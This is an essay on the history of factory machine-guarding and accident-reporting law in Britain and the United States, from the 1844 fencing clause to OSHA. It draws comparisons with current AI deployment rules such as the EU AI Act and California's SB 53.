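# What the history of machine guarding and factory safety law suggests for AI deployment rules

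## Factory injuries, the laws that followed, and the AI rules they are compared with

Machine guarding means putting a barrier or device between a worker and the moving parts of a machine. British statutes call it fencing, and Parliament first required it in 1844, in textile mills. Factory safety law is the wider body of rules that developed alongside guarding in Britain and the United States between 1802 and the 1920s: accident reports, government inspectors, boiler inspection, lawsuits and eventually fixed payments to injured workers regardless of fault. Legislators now face a similar task with artificial intelligence, which firms are already using before anyone fully understands it, and several writers have looked to the history of factories and steam engines for guidance. That history is mixed. Britain's first fencing requirement came 42 years after its first factory statute, and Parliament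 weakened it twelve years later.

### How a steam-powered mill worked

A steam-powered textile mill usually had a single source of power. A coal-fired boiler made steam for an engine, which turned a heavy flywheel that kept the motion even. Gearing or belts carried the rotation from the flywheel to long shafts that ran the length of each floor, generally just below the ceiling. Each shaft carried drums and pulleys, which are wheels with a broad flat rim. A leather loop called a strap ran over each of these and down to another pulley on a loom or spinning machine. The shafts, drums and pulleys between the engine and the working machines were called the mill gearing. The sizes of the pulleys set the speed, so a 40-inch pulley turning 100 times a minute drove a 20-inch one at 200.

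To stop one machine, a worker pushed its belt sideways, off the pulley that drove the machine and onto one beside it that spun freely. The shaft overhead kept turning because the same engine drove everything else in the building. At Queen Street Mill in Burnley, a 500-horsepower engine ran 600 looms, and an engine of that size hardly slowed when a sleeve wound round a shaft.

Unlike a hand saw, mill gearing was not driven by the worker and did not stop when the worker did. Much of the danger fell on people doing maintenance, such as oiling a bearing, stitching a worn strap or putting a slipped one back on its drum. In one accident of the early 1850s, a turning shaft caught a man by the neckerchief as he oiled it, then by his clothes, and crushed his arm and chest. Cleaning was also dangerous, according to Eves, a former factory inspector, in *Two steps forward, one step back*, a history of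 British safety law. Stopping the machines reduced output, so children crawled beneath them while they ran, to clear waste cotton and join broken threads.

Factory workers also endangered each other. In *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a history of American factory safety for The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford traces part of the problem to craftsmen's long-standing habit of looking after their own safety. That made sense in a workshop full of hand tools, but in a factory, a repairman could die because somebody else started the machine he was working on. Crawford also quotes an estimate by the economist Mark Aldrich that, in the United States between 1869 and 1927, each extra horsepower per worker was associated with an increase of up to 3% in the injury rate.

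That estimate doesn't show that factories were more dangerous than the work they replaced. In his own encyclopedia survey of American workplace safety, Aldrich leaves the question open because nobody counted the injuries that earlier labourers suffered from animals, ladders and hand tools. Machinery had killed people before steam. Eves reprints a report from 1540 of a child who died in the cog wheel of a horse-driven mill. The inquest found that the wheel had caused the death, and the mill was taken down.

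### The main laws, 1802 to 1970

| Year | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Britain | Health and Morals of Apprentices Act limits mill apprentices to twelve hours' work a day |
| 1833 | Britain | Factory Act creates four paid government inspectors |
| 1844 | Britain | Factory Act requires fencing of mill gearing, and accident reports |
| 1856 | Britain | Amending Act narrows the duty to fence mill gearing |
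| 1877 | United States | Massachusetts passes the first American factory safety law |
| 1878 | Britain | Factory and Workshop Act merges earlier Acts and covers almost all manufacturing |
| 1880 | Britain | Employers' Liability Act widens workers' right to sue, but they must still prove fault |
| 1893 | United States | Safety Appliance Act requires air brakes and automatic couplers on railways |
| 1897 | Britain | Workmen's Compensation Act provides payment for injuries at work without proof of fault |
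| 1911–1921 | United States | Forty-four states pass workers' compensation laws |
| 1937 | Britain | Factories Act replaces the earlier Acts with a single code |
| 1970 | United States | Congress establishes the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |

The early British Acts dealt more with children's hours, schooling and living conditions than with machines, so inspectors had no fencing rule to enforce for their first eleven years. UK Parliament, in its summary of the period, treats the 1844 Act as in effect the country's first health and safety law. According to Eves, the 1856 narrowing of the fencing rule lasted until 1891.

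American factory law was left to the states and started later than Britain's. The US Department of Labor counts fourteen states with factory acts by 1897, twenty years after Massachusetts passed its own. Congress at first legislated only for the railways, and the 1893 Act was the first federal law meant mainly to make work safer. Britain had more than sixty years of public inspection behind it when it adopted compensation in 1897. American states typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand workshops, as The Roots of Progress notes, and they adopted compensation before they had tried inspection much. We therefore can't learn much from American evidence about how compensation compares with a well-enforced guarding law.

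### How dangerous the work was

A count of deaths means little without the number of people at risk, so historians use rates. The simplest is deaths per thousand workers per year. A more precise measure divides injuries by hours worked. In Aldrich's example, ten injuries among 450 people who each worked 2,000 hours come to 10 ÷ (450 × 2,000) × 1,000,000, or 11.1 injuries per million hours.

Nobody can do this calculation for most of the nineteenth century. American figures from before the 1880s are fragmentary because, Aldrich writes, "contemporaries cared little about it." Britain required accident reports from 1844, but at first only from textile mills, and Parliament kept changing which injuries counted. A rise in the British totals could mean more accidents, more factories under the law or a looser definition of a reportable injury.

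The first good comparisons between the two countries come from mines and railways. Aldrich gives these death rates:

| Deaths per thousand workers per year | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Miners, 1890–1894 | 3.29 (anthracite), 2.52 (bituminous) | 1.61 |
| Miners, 1900–1904 | 3.13 (anthracite), 3.53 (bituminous) | 1.28 |
| All railway workers, 1889 | 2.67 | 1.14 |
| All railway workers, 1901 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
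| Train crews, 1889 | 8.52 | 4.26 |
| Train crews, 1901 | 7.35 | 2.21 |

At the 1901 rate, about one in 136 American trainmen died at work in a year, compared with about one in 450 in Britain. British law may explain some of the gap, since Aldrich thinks American courts made accidents cheap for employers. But he also points to geography. American railways carried mostly freight, over lightly built track with few signals, and men had to go between moving freight wagons to couple them. American coal lay near the surface, where the cheapest way of mining it needed a lot of blasting and left miners working with little supervision.

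American deaths from coupling railway cars did fall quickly, from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901, while the railways were fitting the automatic couplers that Congress made compulsory in 1893. The companies had begun installing them after 1888, partly because the couplers raised productivity, so the law sped up a change already under way.

No such comparison exists for factories. Aldrich says it is unclear whether American manufacturing was more dangerous than European, but that by 1900 it was extraordinarily risky by modern standards, with machines and power sources largely unguarded. The best early industrial data series is for American steel, where deaths fell by about two-thirds, from 0.40 per million hours in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939. The earlier rate equals 0.8 deaths a year per thousand workers on a 2,000-hour year, and more for men who worked longer hours.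 Injuries fell faster, from 44.1 to 11.7 per million hours.

Compensation laws, which most states passed in the 1910s, may not explain the whole decline in injuries. The Roots of Progress, drawing on Aldrich's book, puts the steel injury rate at 80.8 per million hours in 1907. If that figure and the one for 1910–1913 come from comparable groups of plants, the rate had dropped by nearly half before most of the laws took effect. Some large firms, including US Steel, started safety programmes before the law changed.

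The improvement was also uneven. The injury rate in American manufacturing fell from 24.2 per million hours in 1926 to 14.9 in 1939, then rose to 18.6 by 1945, after wartime plants had taken on many new workers. In 1970 it was 15.2, slightly above its 1939 level.

Guarding moving parts would not have prevented most of the deaths in the steel mills of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in the year to June 1907. The reformer Crystal Eastman investigated every fatal work accident in the county that year, and The Roots of Progress gives her breakdown. The rolls that shaped the metal caused ten of the 195 deaths in the mills. Cranes caused 42, the yard railways 31 and explosions of hot metal 22, while 24 men died in falls.

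### Developers, deployers and deployment rules

An AI developer is an organisation that builds a model or system, and a deployer is one that uses it in its own work or services. For example, a company that trains a language model is a developer, and a hospital that uses the model to sort referral letters is a deployer. One firm can be both. The nearest factory equivalents are the machine maker and the mill owner, and the nineteenth-century Factory Acts put most of their duties on the mill owner.

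A deployment rule is any requirement, legal or voluntary, that applies when an AI system is released or used. Today's rules fall into roughly the same types as the factory measures:

| Type of rule | Factory counterpart | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Fencing | The European Union's AI Act (2024), for systems classed as high-risk |
| Incident reports | Accident reports | California's SB 53 (2025) |
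| Government testing | Factory inspection | Model tests by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Outside audit | Boiler inspection by private associations and insurers | New York City's Local Law 144 (2021), on automated hiring tools |
| Liability | Injury lawsuits and workers' compensation | The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers software |

Some of these comparisons are inexact. Factory inspectors visited mills that were already running, whereas government testers often examine a model before its release and with the developer's consent. The AI rules also apply to different parties. California's SB 53 binds developers, while the New York law binds deployers, specifically employers and employment agencies.

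### Who has made the comparison

The oldest of these comparisons, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992), predates modern AI and covers the software that controls reactors, aircraft and radiation machines. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted it in 2021. Leveson argued that steam engines improved much faster than anyone's understanding of boilers, so the safety valves and melting plugs that engineers added did not stop the explosions. She concluded that software standards should set criteria for an acceptable method and leave the choice of method open, and that governments would step in if engineers did not raise their own standards first.

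By contrast, a legal argument published in 2026 calls for AI law to include technical detail, set up a central expert body, and govern how systems are used as well as how firms build them. It concerns SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and draws its evidence from steamboat boilers and the American food and drug laws of 1906. The steamboat law of 1838 required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and boats kept exploding. Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852 and created a central inspection service in 1871. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 regulated labels and left the government to prove that a product was harmful. The argument also calls for AI law to adapt quickly, which is hard to reconcile with detailed rules because, as Leveson worried, a standard that names a particular technique falls behind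 the technology.

Crawford concludes that compensation did more for safety than regulation, because it put a price on each injury and left firms to find the cheapest way to prevent it. His history doesn't mention AI, but this lesson is general. He also says that the regulation was barely enforced, and that he does not know how results in Europe compared.

Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* assumes that AI is little more than prediction from large amounts of data, which is no longer true of recent systems. Its historical claim can be judged separately. It argues that governments do best to regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, and cites the railways as proof, saying that the law dealt with rates and worker safety, not with tracks and switches. The Safety Appliance Act fits that view poorly, since Congress protected railway workers by specifying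 the brakes and couplers.

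## Rules that required dangerous machinery to be fenced

Under section 21 of the Factory Act 1844, "all parts of the mill-gearing in a factory shall be securely fenced". Dickens Journals Online reproduces the clause in an article from *Household Words*, Charles Dickens's weekly magazine. Parliament stated only the result it wanted, whereas Congress in 1893 told the railways which devices to fit. The 1844 Act did not define secure fencing, and it made no exception for shafts that nobody was likely to touch.

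Looms, spinning frames and other working machines came under section 43, which was much weaker. An inspector who thought a machine dangerous could send the owner a notice, and the owner could take the dispute to arbitrators, who decided whether the machine needed a fence and what kind. But the owner could ignore both the notice and the arbitrators' decision, as John Cobbett, the MP for Oldham, complained in an 1856 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard. The owner risked a penalty only if an accident followed. In one case, an owner altered his machine after receiving a notice, somebody got hurt, and the magistrates held that the alteration had cancelled the notice.

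An owner therefore had to fence a shaft near the ceiling whether or not it was dangerous, but could argue that an exposed machine at floor level was not dangerous. Yet the fine for unfenced gearing was lower. According to Hansard, the Earl of Derby told the House of Lords when introducing the 1856 bill that failing to enclose dangerous machinery carried a fine of £5 to £20. Parliament had forgotten to set a fine for unfenced gearing, so a catch-all clause applied, with a fine of £2 to £5.

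### The belief that seven feet was high enough

In 1841 the inspectors questioned more than 100 millowners, managers, surgeons, machine makers and workers. According to Cobbett, all of them thought it necessary to box in upright shafts, and horizontal shafts less than six or seven feet from the floor. The 1844 Act left out the height limit, but the inspectors enforced the Act as if it included one. Saunders, one of the inspectors, said that a shaft above seven feet could not cause an accident. According to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History Of Factory Legislation* (1911), this partial enforcement lasted nine years.

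People walking below a high shaft couldn't reach it, but people also climbed up to it to oil the couplings or whitewash the ceiling. The leather straps were dangerous too, even to someone who never touched the shaft. When a strap came off its drum and settled on the bare, turning shaft, it could grip and wind round the shaft, which millworkers called lapping, and pull up anyone who was holding it.

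Luke Carter, aged eighteen, was killed in 1855 while helping to repair the main strap in his mill. He was holding the broken strap while another man joined the ends. They had slipped it off the drum and onto the shaft, which was still turning. The strap caught Carter and carried him up to the shaft, eight feet five and a half inches above the floor. A sub-inspector found no casing, hook or other device to keep the strap off the shaft, and concluded that any such device would have prevented the death. The magistrates dismissed the prosecution because of the shaft's height.

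A year earlier, the mill's owner, an MP for South Lancashire, had joined a deputation that assured the Home Secretary, Lord Palmerston, that shafts at that height were harmless. Cobbett told the Commons about other cases, including one at a mill near Lancaster owned by the brother of the deputation's first speaker. A man lost an arm there within about a week of the deputation's visit to Palmerston. By 1855 *Household Words* was reporting accidents at shafts nearly fifteen feet up.

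### The strap-hook

Mills in Yorkshire already had a cheap remedy, the strap-hook. This was a rectangular hook fixed beside the drum to catch any strap that came off, so that the strap hung still without touching the shaft. Parallel rods did the same job. According to Cobbett, few Yorkshire mills lacked hooks, and nearly half of Lancashire mills had them. The millowners' own deputation had recommended hooks to Palmerston.

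The best evidence that the hooks worked came from Redgrave, the inspector for Yorkshire and neighbouring areas. About 1,500 of the 2,000 factories in his district had hooks in at least some departments, and in six months he received no report of an accident from a lapping strap. *Household Words* printed his findings in January 1856, together with a joint statement by the inspectors that none of them knew of such an accident where hooks had been properly fitted. Six months is a short time, and Redgrave had no comparison group, but many of the hooks had been up for years. He also reported that none of the many thousands of hooks in his district had caused an accident, contrary to the engineer William Fairbairn's prediction that they would make accidents worse.

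Hooks did not protect workers whose clothes touched the shaft. In October 1855, Michael Lacey was standing on a ladder in a mill near Wigan, holding a strap clear while a colleague tightened it, when he leaned over and the shaft caught his sleeve. He died at once. *Household Words* estimated that hooks and similar devices would prevent about half of the avoidable accidents. To prevent the rest, owners would have to case the shaft or stop the engine while people worked near it.

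### Four instructions in two years

Palmerston asked the inspectors in 1854 why the accidents continued, and they decided to enforce section 21 in full. They then changed their instructions three times:

| Date of circular | What millowners had to do |
|---|---|
| 31 January 1854 | Fence every shaft, however high |
| 15 March 1854 | Ignore the January circular for now and choose their own precautions, such as strap-hooks |
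| 23 January 1855 | Fence every horizontal shaft; below seven feet, only a fixed casing would count |
| 3 March 1856 | Fit hooks or rods beside each drum; above seven feet, no casing needed |

Palmerston ordered the March 1854 retreat after meeting the deputation. The new circular suggested precautions besides hooks, such as close-fitting clothes and whitewashing only when the machinery was still. It said the best proof that a precaution was sufficient would be the absence of accidents, and it threatened prosecution if somebody was hurt in a mill that had taken no precautions. So an owner could learn that his precautions were inadequate only after someone was hurt. Few owners followed the suggestions, and the deaths continued. The Home Office reversed itself in January 1855, when Palmerston wrote that the law's purpose was "to prevent accidents, not to punish for them."

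The third circular did not explain what would count as secure fencing above seven feet. Leonard Horner, the inspector for the north of England, tried to explain it in a covering letter. He accepted hooks as protection against lapping straps but warned that hooks alone did not make a shaft secure. Just over thirteen months later, he and his colleagues accepted hooks as sufficient in a circular, writing that they "continue to hold" this view. Horner then advertised in the Manchester newspapers that the inspectors did not require hooks at all.

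None of these circulars had the force of law, because section 2 of UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* had taken away the inspectors' power to make rules. Inspectors could say what they would prosecute, but only a court could decide what "securely fenced" meant.

### The millowners' case

Colonel John Wilson Patten, who introduced the 1856 bill, had visited mills all over Lancashire. One in Preston had several miles of shafting, all of it out of reach, as far as he could see. Its owner had spent heavily on safety and had put the shafts near the ceiling because he believed this satisfied the law. Under the strict reading, he was now breaking the law along their whole length. Derby spoke of mills with eight or nine miles of shafting.

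Patten also had a good point that the law was strict about the shafts but lenient about the working machines, which he thought far more dangerous. In one mill the inspector had ordered the owner to fence all the shafting, but the danger Patten noticed came from the machinery below, for which the law allowed arbitration. He wanted a single procedure for shafts and machines. Arbitration had a reasonable record by his side's figures. Derby said owners had used it only seventeen times and had lost fourteen of those cases.

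Thomas Milner Gibson, another supporter of the bill, asked how anyone could obey a law whose meaning the judges and inspectors could not agree on. The argument was that if even Horner thought uniform fencing impossible, somebody had to have discretion, and an independent arbitrator would be fairer than the inspector or the owner. This persuaded people with no stake in the mills. Joseph Brotherton, who had worked for every factory bill since 1816, also believed that nobody could carry out the law as it stood. Sir George Grey, by then Home Secretary, pointed out that a drum could not be fenced because the strap had to run on and off it.

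Outside Parliament, the owners' best-known advocate was Harriet Martineau, author of the pamphlet *The factory controversy: A Warning Against Meddling Legislation* (1855). According to *Compassion Without Compensation*, a thesis on Victorian novelists and industrial injury (Raw, 2013), a London review rejected the piece as intemperate, and the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which the millowners had founded in April 1855, paid her 100 guineas and printed it. She thought the fencing clause was impracticable and the ordinary law of negligence was sufficient. She also disputed the scale of the problem, estimating deaths on the shafts themselves at eleven or twelve a year across the whole industry.

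The owners also raised engineering objections. They said that wooden casings would fill with cotton fluff and spread fire through the mill, and that they would get in the way of oiling. Another MP, Muntz, argued that a fence round a drum would simply give a man something else to be dashed against.

### The case for enforcing the Act

Cobbett answered that the Act didn't require anyone to box in miles of shafting. It didn't contain the words "boxing" or "casing", and owners could choose any secure method, as most already had. He saw no reason to change the law for a minority, mostly in Lancashire, who refused to fit a device that their competitors used every day.

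The inspectors' reports also dealt with the claim that casing was impossible. Howell, who covered the west of England, wrote that mills there had tried it on a large enough scale, and for long enough, to show that it was practical and safe. The Scottish inspector, Sir John Kincaid, supplied prices, which *Household Words* printed:

| Length of shaft cased | Cost | Cost per foot |
|---|---|---|
| 350 feet | £6 | about 4 pence |
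| 251 feet | £8 4s | about 8 pence |
| 324 feet, in iron | £16 4s | 1 shilling (12 pence) |

At these rates, casing eight miles of shafting would have cost about £720 to £2,100, excluding the labour of opening the casings to oil the bearings. That was a large sum, but a firm that could build a mill that large could probably have afforded it. Strap-hooks cost far less. However, the £5 maximum fine for unfenced gearing was less than the cost of the cheapest of the three casing jobs, so an owner who considered only the fine had no reason to do the work.

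Henry Morley, who wrote the *Household Words* articles, reported deaths less carefully than prices. In April 1854 *Household Words* listed 106 deaths in three years and blamed them all on the seven-foot allowance, although the accidents it described included boiler explosions. Martineau was right to separate deaths on shafts from the rest, but she left out everyone who had been maimed, and at one point she gave her shaft figure as the total for all factory machinery. The inspectors had counted 39 machinery deaths in the latest year. On either count, the shaft deaths were few for so large an industry, and many of them could have been prevented cheaply.

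Both sides also argued about blame. John Cheetham, an MP who supported the bill, said that the inquest jury had put Carter's death down to his own conduct. A Royal Commission had answered this argument in 1833, when it first proposed a fencing law. The commissioners reasoned that children were certain to be careless, so employers had to guard against it. They also argued that no adult loses a limb on purpose, and that an injury was evidence that the victim had taken all the care he could.

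### The Queen's Bench ruling and the 1856 Act

The case that forced a decision on the fencing rule arose from an accident in a Lancashire mill whose shafts ran seven feet or more above the floor. The owner lost the first trial. At the second, Mr Justice Cresswell ruled that the height of the shaft was itself a secure fence, and the jury found for the owner. The Court of Queen's Bench then overruled Cresswell. Lord Campbell, who headed the court, held that the Act applied as written and that owners had to fence all mill gearing, dangerous or not. Raw identifies the decision as *Doel v Sheppard* (1856).

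The ruling gave the owners the legal certainty they had said they wanted, but it also put nearly all of them in breach. An MP named Hardy suggested that Parliament make strap-hooks compulsory in certain cases. That would have made the duty clear and cheap to meet, and would have dealt with the most common complaint on each side. Grey had considered the idea but hesitated because experts disagreed about which devices were secure. Hooks alone would also have left workers like Lacey unprotected.

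Grey backed Patten's bill instead, with amendments, and it became law that summer. The Factory Act 1856 kept the duty to fence mill gearing only where women, young people and children were liable to come into contact with it. For other gearing, an inspector had to serve a notice, and the owner could go to arbitration. According to Hansard, Derby told the Lords that the manufacturers and the Home Secretary had agreed the wording, so it would not be changed. Campbell also supported the bill. He stood by his reading of the 1844 Act but did not believe its drafters had meant what they wrote.

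The bill did fix one fault: an owner who lost an arbitration and still did nothing would now face a penalty whether or not anyone had been hurt. In practice this made no difference, because the inspectors stopped serving notices. The arbitrator had to be skilled in building the type of machine in question, and Horner objected that such people knew how machines worked but not how workers got caught in them. They also did business with millowners. The inspectors considered the procedure biased and were unwilling to use it, so nobody enforced fencing outside the narrower duty.

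The inspectors also wrote in their report of January 1857 that the law still protected people who worked beside the gearing every day and knew the danger, but no longer protected someone sent up a ladder for an unusual job, who had less idea of the risk. Lord Shaftesbury, who had campaigned for the earlier factory laws, had raised a similar objection in the Lords on behalf of young men just over eighteen, who he thought were as exposed to mill gearing as anyone.

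### How Britain returned to a strict duty

Parliament repealed the 1856 Act in 1878 but kept two classes of machinery. The section headings of UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* distinguish machinery that owners always had to fence from other dangerous machinery, which they had to fence after a notice. In 1891, Parliament restored more of the strict duty by extending it to dangerous parts of machinery, whether or not an inspector had objected. Irish Statute Book's *Factory and Workshop Act 1891* also allowed the Home Secretary to certify a machine or process as dangerous and so bring it under special rules.

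The Factories Act 1937 settled the old dispute over height with a compromise. Employers had to fence all transmission machinery, the later name for mill gearing, unless its position or construction made it as safe as a fence would. This was close to Cresswell's 1856 reading, but the machinery now had to be that safe for everyone working on the premises, not only for women and children. The Act still made an allowance for men who had to oil or examine machinery in motion, on conditions that the Home Secretary could set.

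A separate clause prohibited employers from letting an idle driving belt rest on a revolving shaft, but let them choose the device to prevent it. This hazard had killed Carter 82 years before Parliament explicitly banned it. Elsewhere, the Act allowed the Home Secretary to require a particular type of guard on a particular class of machine, but an employer who used something at least as effective had a defence. Neither side in 1856 had proposed this combination, which addresses Grey's worry about experts who disagree.

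For other machines, employers had to fence every dangerous part, and the courts enforced this duty even when complying made the machine unusable. In 1951 a steelworks fitter named Frost hurt his thumb on a grindstone. The stone had a hood above and a rest below, with six or seven inches left exposed for grinding. The trial judge thought this secure enough, since a fully covered grindstone would be useless. In the Court of Appeal (*John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost*, 1954), Lord Justice Somervell agreed, writing that Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones," but his two colleagues decided for Frost.

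In 1955 the House of Lords upheld the ruling that the duty to fence was absolute and the employer was liable, according to LawTeacher's summary of *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost*. Campbell had taken the same position in 1856, but this time Parliament did not weaken the general duty. Factories kept using grindstones and paid compensation when someone was injured. Regulations made in 1970 then set out specific guards for abrasive wheels, replacing a duty that nobody could perform.

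In the 1940s the House of Lords held that the absolute duty to fence dangerous machinery only required employers to keep workers away from the machine. An employer was therefore not in breach when a broken part flew out and hit someone.

### Wisconsin's commission and the American press rule

Wisconsin's 1911 law, largely the work of the economist John R. Commons, used another way to define a general duty. It required every employer to provide a workplace as safe as the nature of the work reasonably allowed, and it created an Industrial Commission with power to decide what that meant for each trade and machine. Committees of employers, workers and technical experts drafted the detailed codes, which the commission issued as orders with the force of law. An employer who thought an order unreasonable had to object to the commission before going to court.

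The British inspectors lacked this power in 1854. If they could have issued a binding order on strap-hooks after a hearing, owners would have known what to fit, and the inspectors could have required casings later where hooks were not enough. The commission could also revise a code without asking the legislature to reopen the whole law, which gave Patten his chance. But the system depended on the quality of the commission and on employers not dominating its committees.

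Detailed codes can still demand too much. In 1971 the new federal safety agency, OSHA, adopted a private industry standard for mechanical power presses, which stamp metal between the two halves of a die. The standard's ban on "hands in dies" required employers to arrange the work so that operators never needed to reach between the halves to place or remove a part. This would have removed the hazard instead of relying on a guard. But many shops made short runs of different parts and fed their presses by hand, and employers argued that they could not automate all of that work by the 1974 deadline.

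OSHA withdrew the ban that December, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Employers who let operators reach into the die still had to provide guards or devices to protect their hands. This rule was weaker than the ban but still specific, and it applied to every press operator. The outcome was therefore milder than in 1856, when Parliament left most adult men in the mills with no protection until an inspector served a notice.

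### Safeguard duties for AI

The same two questions apply to AI rules: what does the law itself specify, and who decides whether a safeguard is good enough?

| Rule | What the law fixes | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Factory Act 1844, section 21 | A result: secure fencing | A court, after a dispute |
| Factory Act 1844, section 43 | Nothing before an inspector's notice | Arbitrators |
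| Wisconsin law of 1911 | A result: reasonable safety | A commission, by binding order |
| OSHA press rule of 1971 | A method of working | The agency, in advance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Results, and a process for managing risk | The developer first, with technical standards as a guide, then the authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework | The developer |

The EU's duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit, though the EU has postponed their start. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Both articles require results, as section 21 did, and "appropriate" is no more precise than "securely". One of the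 few exact safeguards applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act avoids the impossible demand that undid the 1844 Act. Developers must identify foreseeable risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system, and reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be acceptable. Like the commissioners of 1833, the EU expects some human carelessness and requires planning for it, so a developer can't dismiss every accident as Cheetham dismissed Carter's. The rule is weak because the developer is the first to judge what risk is acceptable, and for most high-risk systems no outside body checks that judgement before release.

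European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in these general terms. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. This is a clear improvement on the inspectors' circulars, because a standard has a defined legal effect and no single official can reverse it in a newspaper. But the EU, like Parliament in 1844, passed the duty before working out what it meant. Until the standards are ready, developers can repeat with some justification Milner Gibson's complaint that they don't know what the law requires.

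Lawmakers must also decide how much protection a standard should give those who follow it. Manufacturers asked the 1833 commission for a similar arrangement, in which inspectors would tell them which parts to fence and an owner who obeyed would have no further responsibility. The commissioners agreed that inspectors should specify the fencing, but not that obeying should end an owner's responsibility. The EU's approach is fairly similar. Authorities can challenge the presumption and order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still proves dangerous.

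The 1856 Act's worst feature was that it tied protection to people's ordinary work, when many of the accidents happened during unusual jobs. The EU Act has a similar problem, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer intended. Suppose a company buys a general writing assistant and a manager starts using it to rank job applicants. The EU Act transfers the developer's duties to a deployer who starts using a system for a high-risk purpose. This covers the case in law, but it relies on the deployer noticing that the purpose has changed, and a busy manager may not notice.

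SB 53, by contrast, requires the largest developers of advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than fifty people. The framework has to explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it takes account of recognised standards. A developer can change the framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Because each developer writes its own framework, nobody can complain of contradictory instructions or an unattainable duty.

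For the same reason, California's law sets no minimum standard. A Lancashire millowner under such a rule could have published a framework stating that shafts above seven feet were safe, described how he had considered the Yorkshire hooks, and fitted none. He would have broken the law only by failing to do what he had promised. Publication has some value, because workers, journalists and rival firms could compare his framework with others and ask why he had no hooks. But Lancashire owners already knew about the hooks in 1855, and their own deputation had praised them, yet many owners still did not fit them. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions each year but, unlike the Wisconsin commission, it can't order a safeguard that experience has shown to work.

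The fines are also small for these firms. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the framework duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or, for large firms, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

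## Accident reports and injury statistics

The 1844 Act required mills to report accidents as well as fence machinery, which is why millowners and their critics could argue over numbers of deaths and lost hands in the 1850s. In *Legislation and Accident Prevention*, Kipling and Gow, two senior factory inspectors of the 1960s, describe attempts to count accidents before mills had to report them. One inspector wrote around 1840 that he had heard of eleven accidents in a few months. Four people had died, including an eight-year-old boy who was bringing his father's breakfast when an unguarded shaft caught him. Robert Baker, an inspector in Leeds, asked a hospital for its figures. It had treated 261 people for mill injuries, 95 of them under fifteen, but he could not tell how many others had gone to another hospital or a private doctor.

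### The surgeon's report

Under the 1844 Act, a mill's occupier had to notify a doctor called the certifying surgeon whenever an injury kept a worker from returning by nine o'clock the next morning. Nobody had to judge first how serious the injury was or who had caused it. The surgeon had to investigate without delay and report the cause to the inspector, according to a summary by R. W. Cooke-Taylor, himself an inspector, in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*.

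Parliament gave this job to a doctor because of an earlier problem with child labour. The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills, but England did not register births until 1837, so a mill needed a medical certificate that each child looked old enough. Hutchins and Harrison describe how the inspectors received certificates from dentists and cow-doctors. Many qualified surgeons depended on mill owners' goodwill for their practice. Rickards, the first inspector for Manchester, decided to accept certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary objected, then gave way. In 1844 Parliament let every inspector appoint surgeons and excluded anyone who ran a factory or had a financial interest in one, so accident reporting began with an investigator who did not owe his appointment to the mill.

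The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* required the occupier to send written notice of an accident at once to both the inspector and the surgeon, or face a fine of up to £5. The surgeon had an inspector's powers for the investigation and could enter any room to which the injured person had been taken. He had to report within 24 hours of investigating, and the government paid him between three and ten shillings. He had no particular training in machinery, so his reports were probably more reliable on injuries than on their causes.

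Kipling and Gow list the main versions of the threshold for a report:

| Year | Non-fatal injuries that mills had to report |
|---|---|
| 1844 | Worker unable to return by 9 a.m. the next day |
| 1871 | Worker absent for 48 hours (already the rule in iron mills and blast furnaces from 1867) |
| 1891 | Worker unable to do five hours' work on any of the next three days |
| 1906 | Worker absent for one day after a machinery accident, or more than seven days after any other |
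| 1925 | Worker unable to earn full wages at the usual job for more than three days |

The accident figures for 1850 would have included a weaver who missed one day's work after catching her hand in a loom, but the figures for 1875 would not have. In 1911 an official committee concluded that it could not use the figures to prove, or even indicate, that safety improvements had reduced accidents.

### How the millowners used the figures

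*Death's Cyphering-Book* (1855), an article in *Household Words*, reports the chairman's speech at the Manchester meeting that founded the millowners' National Association. He complained that people who quoted the accident figures never gave the number of workers. He counted about 4,000 accidents a year, serious and minor, among 700,000 workers, or one for every 175. There were 42 deaths, or about one for every 17,000 workers. He added that coal mines were much worse.

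He was right to ask for a rate. His figures give 0.06 deaths per thousand workers, and British miners were still dying at about 27 times that rate in the early 1890s. But most of the 700,000 workers never climbed a ladder to a turning shaft. The average understated the risk to the few who did, and nobody had counted them. A low average also did not show that the deaths were too expensive to prevent.

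Henry Morley replied that murder and burglary also touched a small share of the population, and nobody proposed to do without the police. He also denied that arithmetic could settle a moral question. He was right, but without the number of workers nobody could tell whether a rise in deaths meant that mills had become more dangerous or just more numerous.

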